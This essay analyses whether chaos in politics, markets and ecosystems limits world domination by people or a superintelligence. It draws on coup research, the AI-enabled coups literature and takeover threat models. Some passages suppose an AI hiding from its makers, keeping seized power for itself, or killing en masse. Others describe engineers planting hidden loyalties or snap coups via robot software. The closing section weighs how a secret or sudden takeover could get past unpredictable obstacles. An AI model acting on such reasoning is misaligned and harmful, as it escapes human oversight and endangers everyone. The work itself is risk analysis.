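Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it didn't come to dominate the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the Communists won the civil war in China.

One reason is that the monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and only a few dozen aircraft that could drop them. In May 1949, the Harmon report, a secret military study, assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% and kill 2.7 million people, about a tenth as many as the Soviet Union had lost in winning the Second World War. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

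Another reason is that American leaders weren't willing to start such a war. Pimpale describes how several hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive attack while the Soviet Union had no practical way to strike back, a period that lasted into the 1950s. President Eisenhower was appalled by the likely number of deaths and said there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it.

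American leaders also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1949 the CIA's best guess was that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the United States initially tried to lock in its nuclear advantage, partly by building many more bombs. By the time it had thousands, the Soviet Union could retaliate.

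The American nuclear monopoly is a useful precedent. It lasted four years, which wasn't long enough to turn a scientific lead into an overwhelming military one. A superintelligence might avoid some of the problems the Americans had. It could design the weapons and the factories to mass-produce them at the same time, and an AI acting for itself might have no objection to mass killing. But it would still have to build its arsenal before rivals stole the designs or attacked the factories.

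## Gaining and keeping political power

Rulers have always depended on large numbers of soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders. These people can suddenly stop obeying, and something as small as a rumour about bread may set off the first refusals. Anyone planning to rule the world would have to deal with this, even if they had the strongest army.

### One person in a crowd of a hundred

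In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

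If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, then

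r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when the share of people rioting equals the share whose thresholds have been met. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When most people's thresholds were close to the average, the riot stopped at about six people or fewer. Once the standard deviation passed about 12.2, nearly everyone joined. A poll that measured only the average threshold would miss this change, because the average stayed at 25.

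Some outcomes are much more robust than others. In simulations where people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the riot of 100 usually shrank to a single rioter, but the riot of one rarely grew beyond ten. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in each person's behaviour can make a crowd less sensitive and easier to predict. One likely reason is that someone with a threshold of 2 will occasionally join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot can spread even if nobody has a threshold of 1.

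Repeated attempts also make the result easier to predict. If each gathering in a city has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, ten gatherings have a 65% chance of producing at least one. An agitator could be fairly confident of getting a riot eventually without knowing which crowd would start it.

### Why revolutions surprise their own leaders

In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The Tsar fell within weeks. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, collected many such failed predictions. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him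 when his French visa ran out.

Kuran's explanation is that people hide what they think. Someone who dislikes the government may still praise it in public, because dissent brings punishment. But people suffer when they betray their own beliefs, and those who hate the government most suffer the most. When the opposition seems to be growing, joining it becomes safer. The angriest people switch first, which makes the opposition look stronger and encourages the next angriest to follow.

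Two countries can therefore look equally calm even when one is much closer to revolution. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government openly, and an uprising dies out unless people expect more than half the country to support it. In another, everyone joins the opposition if people expect just over a fifth of the country to support it. There are also countries where no event could start a revolution, because too few people would join even if they expected it to succeed. Neither the government nor its opponents can easily tell which kind of country they are in.

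Kuran deliberately chose revolutions that nobody expected, so his cases don't show how often governments are close to collapse. Slantchev and Matush (2016) object in *The Authoritarian Wager* that theories like his leave out the government's response. By the mid-1980s, specialists had predicted unrest in communist eastern Europe. According to Slantchev and Matush, the real surprise of 1989 was that governments with extensive security forces chose not to use them, even though China's government had crushed protests months earlier.

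They suggest that a ruler may have a reason to stop repressing protest. Indiscriminate repression makes it dangerous for anyone to take to the streets, including the government's supporters. Supporters already have less reason to act than opponents do, because the government survives if everyone stays at home. A ruler who can stop every protest doesn't need to risk allowing any, but one who can't might do better to allow them all and hope that enough supporters turn out.

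### How tipping differs from chaos

A crowd or country that tips in this way isn't chaotic in the strict sense, because it settles down. In Granovetter's basic model, rioters never go home, so their number can only rise until it levels off. Small changes have large effects only near a tipping point. If everyone's threshold is at least 50, for example, raising one person's from 60 to 61 makes no difference.

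Better information therefore helps more in predicting a riot than in predicting the path of a pinball. Anyone who knew all 100 thresholds could work out the result by hand. But the thresholds are hard to find out, because people conceal their views and may not know what they would do until the moment comes. A superintelligence that could read everyone's messages might learn far more than any secret police force has.

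It would still have trouble with a country near a tipping point, where one wrong estimate could reverse the forecast. Real chaos can also decide the outcome. Kuran describes how several crowds happened to meet in Petrograd, the Russian capital, in February 1917: people queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage, 20,000 workers locked out of a factory complex, off-duty soldiers looking for a distraction, and women marching for Women's Day. The Tsarina wrote that they would probably all stay home if the weather were very cold, and no planner could have forecast that day's weather a month earlier.

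The United Nations' development agency similarly distinguishes long-term conditions from short-term triggers in its study of political crises in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin (UNDP, 2026). A planner may be able to see that a government is weakening without knowing which month it will fall.

### Moving a country away from the edge

An actor who wants power may not need to predict a crowd if it can change the crowd's situation. In the version where only one person riots, adding a single paid troublemaker makes two rioters. Both people with threshold 2 then join in, which makes four, and soon everyone is rioting.

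A government can make the riot harder to start without learning anyone's threshold. If heavier penalties raise every threshold by ten, one person breaking a window no longer sets off the riot, because at least ten outsiders are needed to start it.

But the penalties that keep people quiet also stop them from telling the government what they think, so it may not know how large its margin is. AI surveillance might help, although people who know that a machine reads their messages will change what they write. AI persuasion might also raise thresholds, if its effects lasted long enough.

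The actor could also try to rely on fewer people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could make this possible. Anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to control the streets and officials to run the country, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI could do this work, a few people, or even one, might take over a country with hardly anyone else's cooperation.

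Davidson and his co-authors worry about three developments. A head of state might get the army to use AI that obeyed the leader personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a loyalty to themselves into systems that the government later relied on. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning.

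A simple calculation shows how much needing fewer people could help a plot. If a plot requires 50 people and each independently has a 95% chance of going along with it, the chance that all 50 do is 8%. If it requires five, the chance is 77%. In real coups, though, officers don't decide independently, because each is trying to guess what the others will do.

### How often coups succeed, and why

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, 408 failed attempts, and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Plotters succeeded in 54% of attempts, or 41% of all cases if the conspiracies count as failures. The true rate is probably lower, because some abandoned plots must have stayed secret.

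The success rate of coups has also changed over time. Pew Research Center (2017) found that well over half of attempts between 1946 and 1969 succeeded, but only a quarter of the 24 attempts made by then in the 2010s. Coups later became more common again in Africa. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven there between 2020 and 2025.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is more like a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what everyone else is doing, than a battle or an election. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters try to convince the army that nearly everyone in it already supports them. Officers who believe this join the coup, which makes the claim true. This is one reason plotters so often seize the main radio station to broadcast it.

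Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) attributes this to the connections that let senior officers make victory look certain. In Moscow in August 1991, high-ranking plotters failed even though they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey them and called off an attack on the parliament.

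Coups usually involve little bloodshed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports that officers told Singh they didn't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. A coup researcher writing in Telangana Today reports that coups succeed 85% of the time when nobody threatens force, but less than 40% of the time when they kill more than 1,000 people. A coup may stay peaceful because the army is already united behind it, so these figures don't show that unpopular plotters could win by avoiding violence.

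Beliefs about who will win don't explain every result. Orbach points out that the Turkish plotters of 2016 seized a major television station and still lost. President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. In Benin in December 2025, soldiers announced a takeover on state television. allAfrica's *How Africa Can Halt the 'New Wave' of Coups* (2025) reports that the coup failed after the presidential guard and regional partners stepped in.

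Luck can be decisive too. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 needed him dead, because they expected soldiers to stay loyal to him while he lived. Their bomb went off a few feet from him, but he survived, perhaps because someone had moved the briefcase containing it behind a heavy table support. When the radio announced that he was alive, even some of the plotters' supporters deserted them.

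### Would machines make a coup easier?

Robot soldiers might remove much of this uncertainty, because they would have no careers to protect and no reason to care which side the other robots expected to win. A rumour that the coup was failing could not make them switch sides unless their programming allowed it.

One objection is that someone has to build the robot army first, while human soldiers and officials can still refuse to help. Legislators could require military AI to obey the law, have independent experts search it for hidden loyalties, and divide control among several people. Davidson and his co-authors recommend safeguards of this kind. These safeguards would be hard to maintain if a rival country were automating its army quickly, because each delay would look dangerous. Each new system might also seem reasonable by itself, so soldiers and officials might see no obvious moment to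 refuse.

Robot armies could also make a coup's outcome depend more on very few people. A plotter in a human army has to win over one regiment after another, but a single engineer might carry out a "snap coup" by changing the software that every robot runs. The outcome might then depend on whether one engineer was loyal or had noticed a suspicious line of code. Such a coup might be no easier to predict than one that depends on a crowd, and the public would have much less chance to stop it.

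A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* raises a different problem for human plotters, who would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it during the takeover. If its goals differed from theirs, it could keep the power for itself. This is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but it doesn't make domination less likely overall, since the AI might end up in charge instead.

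The plotters would also need AI that could run infrastructure as well as fight. If people still ran the power stations and repaired the data centres, they could go on strike. Robots could threaten them, but they could still work slowly or make mistakes on purpose. How long this protection lasted would depend on how soon machines could do this physical work.

### Keeping power

Gaining power and keeping it are different problems. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain another list of coups, count one as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In January 2022, army officers seized power in Burkina Faso and met that standard, but another group of officers removed their leader eight months later. The new ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, promised to restore civilian rule by July 2024. The Institute for Security Studies reports that he instead extended military rule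 by five years.

A coup is over quickly, so the plotters don't need to forecast events years ahead, but they may get only one chance. A ruler has to survive every later shock but can watch what happens and respond, which is a form of closed-loop control. Kuran thinks revolutionary governments so often persecute people who fought for them partly because the new leaders have just seen how fast support can disappear, and they know that some of their public supporters privately preferred the old government.

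Even a small yearly risk of losing power adds up. A government with a 5% chance of falling each year is more likely than not to fall within 14 years, and its chance of lasting a century is 0.6%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But if the risk is 5% a year for the first decade and then halves every decade, as the government learns from its mistakes and removes its enemies, it has a 36% chance of never falling. A ruler could therefore stay in power permanently without foreseeing every danger, if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough.

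Obedient machines could remove one of the largest dangers to a ruler, a coup, by replacing guards who might conspire. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a dataset in which coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 times leaders lost power by irregular means between 1945 and 2015.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go much further, arguing that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. AI systems needn't age or die. An institution could keep many exact copies of its goals, compare them regularly and correct any that had changed. It could also have as many loyal AI police as its computers and robots could run. These abilities address several of the ways governments have fallen, but nobody has run even a small institution like this for ten years, so the estimate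 of millions of years is purely theoretical.

Succession is the best-known weakness of personal rule. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, points out that the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died because the next leaders wanted something different. But *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine out of ten cases. The Kim family, for example, has ruled North Korea for three generations.

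An AI ruler would avoid the problem of death, and a human ruler might leave AI systems behind to carry out their wishes. Those systems would still have to decide what the wishes meant in situations the ruler never imagined. Comparing copies of a file can show that it hasn't changed but can't settle a disagreement about how to apply it.

Internal division could start between AIs that begin as identical copies. One that runs the police and another that runs the factories may learn different things and then give different advice. AIs that can't learn may fail to deal with a new threat, but if they can learn, the ruler has to make sure that their goals stay the same as their knowledge grows. Frequent checks might catch small differences early, though the ruler would also have to trust the people or AIs doing the checking.

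Policies can also have effects that rulers did not intend. The Shah of Iran gave the press more freedom in the late 1970s, partly to avoid seeming to give in to American pressure over human rights, and Kuran thinks this helped the opposition grow. Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was meant to make China rich but caused a famine that killed tens of millions. Mao lost some influence for a few years, but he regained it and led China until he died in 1976. Unintended effects will often keep a ruler from creating a particular kind of society, because few outcomes would count as success, but a ruler who only wants to stay in charge can survive many such failures, especially if guarded by machines.

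## Markets and ecosystems

An obedient army still needs money, equipment and food. Most people get these from markets and ecosystems, which are both hard to predict, but in different ways. Intelligence can help more with one than the other.

### How traders use up patterns

AI Impacts suspects that markets are somewhat chaotic, because many people interact in them in complicated ways, but thinks "anti-inductive" is probably a better description. In an anti-inductive system, patterns tend to vanish once participants find and exploit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009) made this argument about share prices. If everyone knew that a $10 share would be worth $30 next month, nobody would sell it for $10, and the price would jump to about $30 today.

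This makes prices hard to predict even when events are easy to predict. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained this using a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of another head is 10/11, so a contract that pays $1 for heads on the next toss should cost about 91 cents. At that price, the buyer makes nothing on average despite knowing a lot about the coin.

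Nobody can expect to profit from movements in the price either. A contract on the toss after next also costs 90.9 cents today. If the next toss is heads, its price will rise to 91.7 cents, and if it is tails, the price will fall to 83.3 cents. Weighted by their probabilities, the two prices average 90.9 cents, which is today's price. The economist Paul Samuelson proved a general version of this result in 1965.

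Weather is chaotic but predictable over short periods, and forecasting it doesn't change it. If share prices were predictable in the same way, traders would buy and sell on forecasts of tomorrow's prices until those forecasts stopped working. Markets therefore tend to remove the short-range predictability that chaos leaves.

There is some direct evidence that traders use up patterns. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 patterns that researchers had said could predict share returns. After publication, the profits from following them were 58% lower than in the original studies. Some of the patterns were probably flukes, but McLean and Pontiff attributed at most 26 percentage points of the fall to that.

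A trader's limit depends on what other traders know, unlike the limit set by chaos. An AI that was first to spot a failing harvest in satellite pictures could profit until the price reflected the shortage. Superior intelligence should therefore help more in a market than on a pinball table, although rivals can learn from an AI's trades by watching the price move.

Markets can still amplify small shocks. A fund might buy $100 of shares with $80 of borrowed money, from a lender that requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the shares' value. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 and the fund's own money shrinks to $15, which can support only $75 of shares. The fund has to sell $20 worth, about a fifth of its holdings, and its selling pushes prices down further. A trader may know that many funds are in this position without knowing which day the selling will start.

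### A small advantage used a thousand times

Someone trying to get rich by trading doesn't need to be right about any particular price. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published a rule for how skill and repetition combine:

IR = IC · √N

IC is the trader's skill, measured as the correlation between forecasts and results, and N is the number of independent bets in a year. IR, the information ratio, is the trader's average yearly gain over the market divided by how much that gain typically varies.

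A trader with an information coefficient (a measure of skill) of 0.05 who makes 1,000 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. If the bets are simple yes-or-no ones, the trader is right 52.5% of the time and has about a 94% chance of coming out ahead over the year.

The most successful example is probably the Medallion fund at Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades by computer. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman reports that an executive at the firm said it was right 50.75% of the time. By Grinold's rule, a trader with that accuracy would need about 11,000 independent bets a year to reach the same ratio of 1.6.

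The rule breaks down if the bets aren't independent. Bets on a thousand different technology companies, for example, may all depend largely on how the technology sector does. If the results of every pair of bets have a correlation of just 0.1, then 1,000 bets reduce risk only as much as about ten independent ones. The ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.16, and the chance of a good year falls from 94% to 56%.

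Large trades also move prices against the trader, roughly in proportion to the square root of their size. Suppose an AI correctly expects a share to rise by 1%, and buying $1 million of it raises the average price paid by 0.1%. That purchase makes $9,000. An order of $100 million makes nothing, because it raises the average price by the full 1%. The most profitable order is about $44 million, which makes about $150,000, so having more capital than that wouldn't help the AI earn more from this forecast.

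The Medallion fund shows how much limits on reinvestment matter. Zuckerman reports that it earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. If a fund could reinvest everything at that rate, $1 million would grow to $6.7 trillion in 31 years. Medallion's actual trading profits were a little over $100 billion, and for years its managers paid out gains to keep the fund at around $10 billion.

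Imitation is a third limit. If copying by rivals halves a trader's skill, the trader needs four times as many independent bets to get the same ratio of return to risk. This could happen quickly if many funds used similar AI models, because the models might find the same patterns at the same time. A superintelligence that nobody could match would suffer less from imitation, but its trades would still move prices.

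### Selling something useful

An AI could also earn money by doing work that people want, which requires much less forecasting. Traders can beat the market only if other traders do worse. A company that sells a useful service benefits its customers too, so it can profit without knowing anything they don't.

In a hypothetical example, an AI checks contracts at a cost of $20 each and charges law firms $60, compared with the $100 they spend now. Each side gains $40 per contract, so the AI makes $40 million a year on a million contracts. If it overestimated demand and gets only 700,000, it still makes $28 million. A trader who misjudged a price by that much could easily lose money.

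Competition limits these profits as well. If a rival offers to check contracts for $25, the AI has to match the price, and its profit on a million contracts falls to $5 million. But the rival first has to build an equally good service, which is usually harder than copying a trade. The AI can also respond by improving its service, and customers will tell it what they want.

An AI hiding from its makers would have other problems, such as opening a bank account and explaining where its money came from. Police and banks might catch it, but these problems have little to do with predicting markets.

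### The AI industry's debts

Even if an advanced AI could earn enough to cover its own costs, companies first need investors' money to build it. A change in bond investors' mood could therefore stop the engineering, which is a serious difficulty for the view that engineering avoids chaotic domains.

According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice as much as in 2025 and about three times what Medallion's traders made in 31 years. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at over $4 trillion. This total includes ordinary debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

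The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses an investment and a customer. The Bank also warns that these financing commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

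A standard formula shows why those expectations matter so much. If a company will pay its owners D next year, its payments grow at a rate g forever, and investors want a return of r, then the company is worth

V = D/(r − g)

With r at 8% and g at 5%, the company is worth 33 times next year's payment. If investors lower their estimate of g to 4%, it is worth 25 times the payment, so a drop of one percentage point in expected growth removes a quarter of its value.

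Investors became less optimistic in November 2026, after the Democrats won the US midterm elections and voters backed limits on data centres. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the broader S&P 500 fell by 4.4%.

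The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose to a record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also cites an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. Later in November, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in one week, although prices then partly recovered.

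A setback of this size would probably delay the industry as a whole. If capacity would otherwise double in a year, losing 30% of the additions leaves it 1.7 times as large instead of twice. At the same rate of growth, builders would catch up in about three months. A long credit crisis would cause a much longer delay, particularly if chipmakers cut back and then had to rebuild their supply chains, which can cause swings in orders.

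A crash could put individual companies out of business, especially those with large debts and little revenue. Bad luck in the markets might decide which company reaches superintelligence first, and someone planning to use one company to dominate the world couldn't rely on that company surviving. But the work could continue elsewhere. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, new owners bought fibre-optic cables cheaply and kept using them. AI chips go out of date much faster than cables, so their next owners would get less use from them.

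Governments can pay for a project that investors have abandoned, as the United States paid for the atomic bomb without expecting a profit. An AI industry would also need less outside money as its revenue grew, and very little if its factories could build more factories. Investors therefore have the most influence early on, when their refusal to invest could give everyone else more time to act.

### How many populations are chaotic

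Ecologists argued for decades about whether chaos was common in nature. Simple equations for animal populations can easily produce it, but one large survey found it in only 1 of 634 records of real populations.

Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch reached a very different result in 2022. They studied 172 records of wild populations, each with at least 30 counts, and found signs of chaos in 34% of them.

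| Group | Share of records that appeared chaotic |
|---|---|
| Phytoplankton (drifting algae) | 81% |
| Zooplankton (drifting animals) | 77% |
| Insects | 43% |
| Bony fish | 29% |
| Birds | 18% |
| Mammals | 16% |

According to Quanta Magazine (2022), earlier researchers had tried to predict each population from its own size alone, ignoring factors like weather and other species. When Rogers and her colleagues restricted their method in the same way, the share of chaotic records fell below 10%. Aaron King, an ecologist who wasn't involved, thought their approach was more sensible than the earlier ones.

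The 34% figure is probably too low for these records. In tests on simulated populations, the method missed 29% of the chaotic ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Correcting for both errors would raise the share to about 45%, if real populations resemble the simulated ones. But many of the records came from the same places, so they may not be independent. When the team treated each place as a single system, 12 of 57 appeared chaotic.

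Chaos was also slower in larger animals. The Lyapunov exponent fell roughly with the sixth root of body weight, so if one chaotic species is a million times heavier than another, errors in forecasts of its population should take about ten times as long to grow. People depend directly on many large, slow-changing species, such as cattle and trees, but these depend on smaller ones.

### Eight years of plankton

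Weather makes wild populations harder to study because it alone could cause the swings in their numbers. *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem by analysing a container of Baltic seawater kept under constant conditions in a laboratory. It held bacteria, algae and several kinds of tiny animals. Researchers counted them twice a week, and the analysis covered 2,319 days.

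The populations never stabilized. Some grew or shrank more than a hundredfold, and different kinds of algae were common at different times. A computer model predicted most groups well a few days ahead but lost much of its accuracy after 15 to 30 days, which is only slightly longer than the prediction horizon for weather.

Benincà and colleagues estimated the Lyapunov exponent in two ways and got about 0.057 and 0.04 per day. At 0.057, a small error doubles every 12 days. Counting the plankton ten times as accurately would add about 40 days to the forecast, but only with a perfect model of how the species affect each other.

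Nobody has such a model. *Probing the limits of predictability* (Massoud, Huisman and colleagues, 2018) used a set of equations to predict four of the groups. On their own, the equations generally did no better than assuming that each population would stay the same. But correcting the model with every new count, about twice a week, cut its typical error by three-quarters. Errors in the model contributed more to the uncertainty than chaos alone would have, so a superintelligence with better equations could probably improve these forecasts, up to the limit set by chaos.

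Even a simple ecosystem can be chaotic. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* describes a laboratory experiment in which chaos arose between two types of the bacterium *E. coli* when their food supply rose and fell regularly.

The overall pattern can still be stable. In a computer model from *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species* (Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte, 2024), each species switches unpredictably between rare and common, while the proportions of rare and common species stay the same. Someone who only needs the sea to contain plenty of plankton may not need to know which kind is common in a given month.

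### Knowing that a population will crash

Even if nobody can predict a population's exact size, it may be easy to predict what a large disturbance will do to it. A simple equation that ecologists often use shows how both can be true:

x(next year) = 3.9 · x · (1 − x)

Here x is the size of a fish population as a share of its largest possible size. The population changes chaotically. If x starts at 0.300 in one lake and 0.301 in another, then after 11 years it is 0.58 in the first and 0.36 in the second.

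If boats catch 80% of the fish each year after they breed, the multiplier 3.9 becomes 0.78, so the population shrinks by at least 22% every year from any starting point. After ten years, it is below a tenth of its original size, and predicting this doesn't require an accurate count of the fish.

The cod stock off Newfoundland is a real example of such a collapse. Boats caught about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, far more than the fish could replace. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, after the number of adult cod had fallen by more than 90%, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Heavy enough fishing was bound to reduce the stock, but the timing of the collapse was much harder to predict. Government scientists overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s, and unusually cold water may have made the final decline steeper.

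The recovery was even harder to predict. Canada's government expected the ban to last two years but didn't formally end it until 2024. The new limit was about 18,000 tonnes, or roughly 2% of the catch in 1968.

### Damaging an ecosystem and managing one

The cod were much easier to destroy than to bring back because far more outcomes count as damage than as success. Anyone who wants particular species in particular numbers must keep the ecosystem within a narrow range of states for years.

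Attempts to manage ecosystems in Australia have both failed and succeeded. In 1935 officials in Queensland released cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles but spread across the north of the country, poisoning native animals that tried to eat them. In 1926 Australians had released a South American moth to attack prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun an area about the size of the United Kingdom. The moth destroyed most of the cactus within about seven years.

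Chaos had little to do with the difference. The moth's caterpillars eat little besides prickly pear, and scientists had tested them on other plants before the release. Nobody had properly checked whether the toads would control the beetles. A superintelligence might avoid many mistakes like this by doing better research.

Chaos would make it harder to hold an ecosystem in an exact state. As with the weather, the main difficulty would be acting on the data, since a controller would need a way to add or remove the right organisms throughout an ocean.

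A manager can sometimes remove the chaos. In the fish equation, catching 30% a year reduces the multiplier to 2.73, and the population then settles at 0.63 of its maximum from almost any starting point. Fishing can have the opposite effect on real populations. *Why fishing magnifies fluctuations in fish abundance* (Anderson et al., 2008) found that fished species off California varied more than unfished ones, apparently because fishing removes the older fish and leaves a younger, less stable population.

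Farmers have managed living things for thousands of years, mainly by simplifying ecosystems. They clear a field, plant one crop and keep removing whatever else grows there. This is closed-loop control with a fairly wide target, since a farmer wants a good harvest and doesn't mind which individual plants produce most of it. It still fails when a disease or drought arrives faster than the farmer can respond.

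### Who needs a living planet

A group that took over the world would still need food, but it could store grain and farm in many places instead of predicting what every insect would do. If the harvests of ten equal-sized regions each typically vary by 20%, independently of one another, the total varies by only about 6%. A change in climate that affected every region at once would be far more dangerous.

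A small ruling group could try to grow its food in sealed buildings, but an experiment in Arizona suggests this is hard. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed structure of just over a hectare with its own farm, forest and miniature ocean. Over 16 months, the oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out.

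The oxygen disappeared mainly because microbes in the rich soil used it up, while the concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide they produced. The designers could in principle have predicted this, so their failure is evidence of ignorance more than of chaos. A superintelligence might build a much better shelter. It could also let the group bring in supplies and replace species that died, which the experiment was designed to avoid.

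A machine economy might not need a working biosphere. The machines would need metals, electricity and cooling, and they would have to withstand storms and dust, but none of this requires a stable food web. Until machines could do all the mining, manufacturing and repairs, though, the economy would depend on human workers, who need food.

An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have to preserve the ecosystems that feed them, or find a replacement that worked as well. An AI that didn't care about people would have no such reason to be careful, and could ruin the oceans as a side effect of building factories without predicting what would happen to any species.

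## Whether a path to dominance can avoid the chaotic domains

Nobody has to master every chaotic domain to dominate the world. One plan might need a war but no elections, and another might need a huge economy but no war. The question is therefore whether any whole path to dominance could succeed, from its first step to its last. Three claims about such paths are easy to confuse:

1. Every path has a step that touches a chaotic domain.
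2. Every path has a step whose success depends on a chaotic domain.
3. That dependence keeps success unlikely.

Every path to dominance almost certainly touches a chaotic domain, but that alone does little to hinder it. A robot factory, for example, is exposed to unpredictable weather and buys metal in unpredictable markets, and it can still work well.

It is hard to show that every path to dominance relies on a chaotic domain in such a way that success depends on an exact state the planner can't foresee, correct or allow for. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Those steps would make a plan depend on investors, voters and luck. But a government that already had money, laboratories and an army could skip most of them.

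Even if every path to dominance depends on a chaotic domain, success may still be likely. The salvage crew that needed a calm sea had only a 5% chance on a date fixed months ahead, but with 60 widely spaced dates to try, its chance would be 95%. Dependence on chaotic domains would protect people only if it kept success unlikely across everyone's attempts combined. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of taking over the world, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%.

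### Three ways past a chaotic domain

A planner can go around a chaotic domain, overwhelm it with a large margin, or keep correcting course within it.

Avoiding a chaotic domain means replacing an unpredictable step with an engineered one that does the same job, as when robots replace soldiers who might refuse an order. The planner needs a substitute and enough time to build it. Building it may also involve unpredictable steps, since a robot army needs factories, which may need investors and a government's permission.

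A plan with a large margin of strength can absorb accidents that nobody predicted. Building that margin takes a lot of resources, and the planner still has to know what kinds of accident are possible, because strength of one kind may be useless against a different threat. For example, an economy ten times the size of a rival's doesn't stop a nuclear missile that survives a surprise attack on the rival's arsenal.

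Correction requires good measurements, quick responses and continued access to whatever the planner is trying to control. It also works only for mistakes that someone can undo, so it can help a company redesign a product that sells badly but can't help a general take back an invasion.

A planner could combine all three, for example by building twice as many robots as the plan needs and repairing faults as they appear. This is harder when the attempt must be secret or sudden, or can't be repeated.

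| | Secret attempt | Sudden attempt | Unrepeatable attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going around | Hard if the substitute is large, such as a robot army | Works if the substitute is ready beforehand | Works if the planner can test the parts separately |
| Large margin | Hard, because large forces are easy to notice | Works | Works against dangers the planner has thought of |
| Correction | Hard, because messages and tests can give the plan away | Fails if events move faster than the corrections | Works for small errors along the way, but not after a fatal one |

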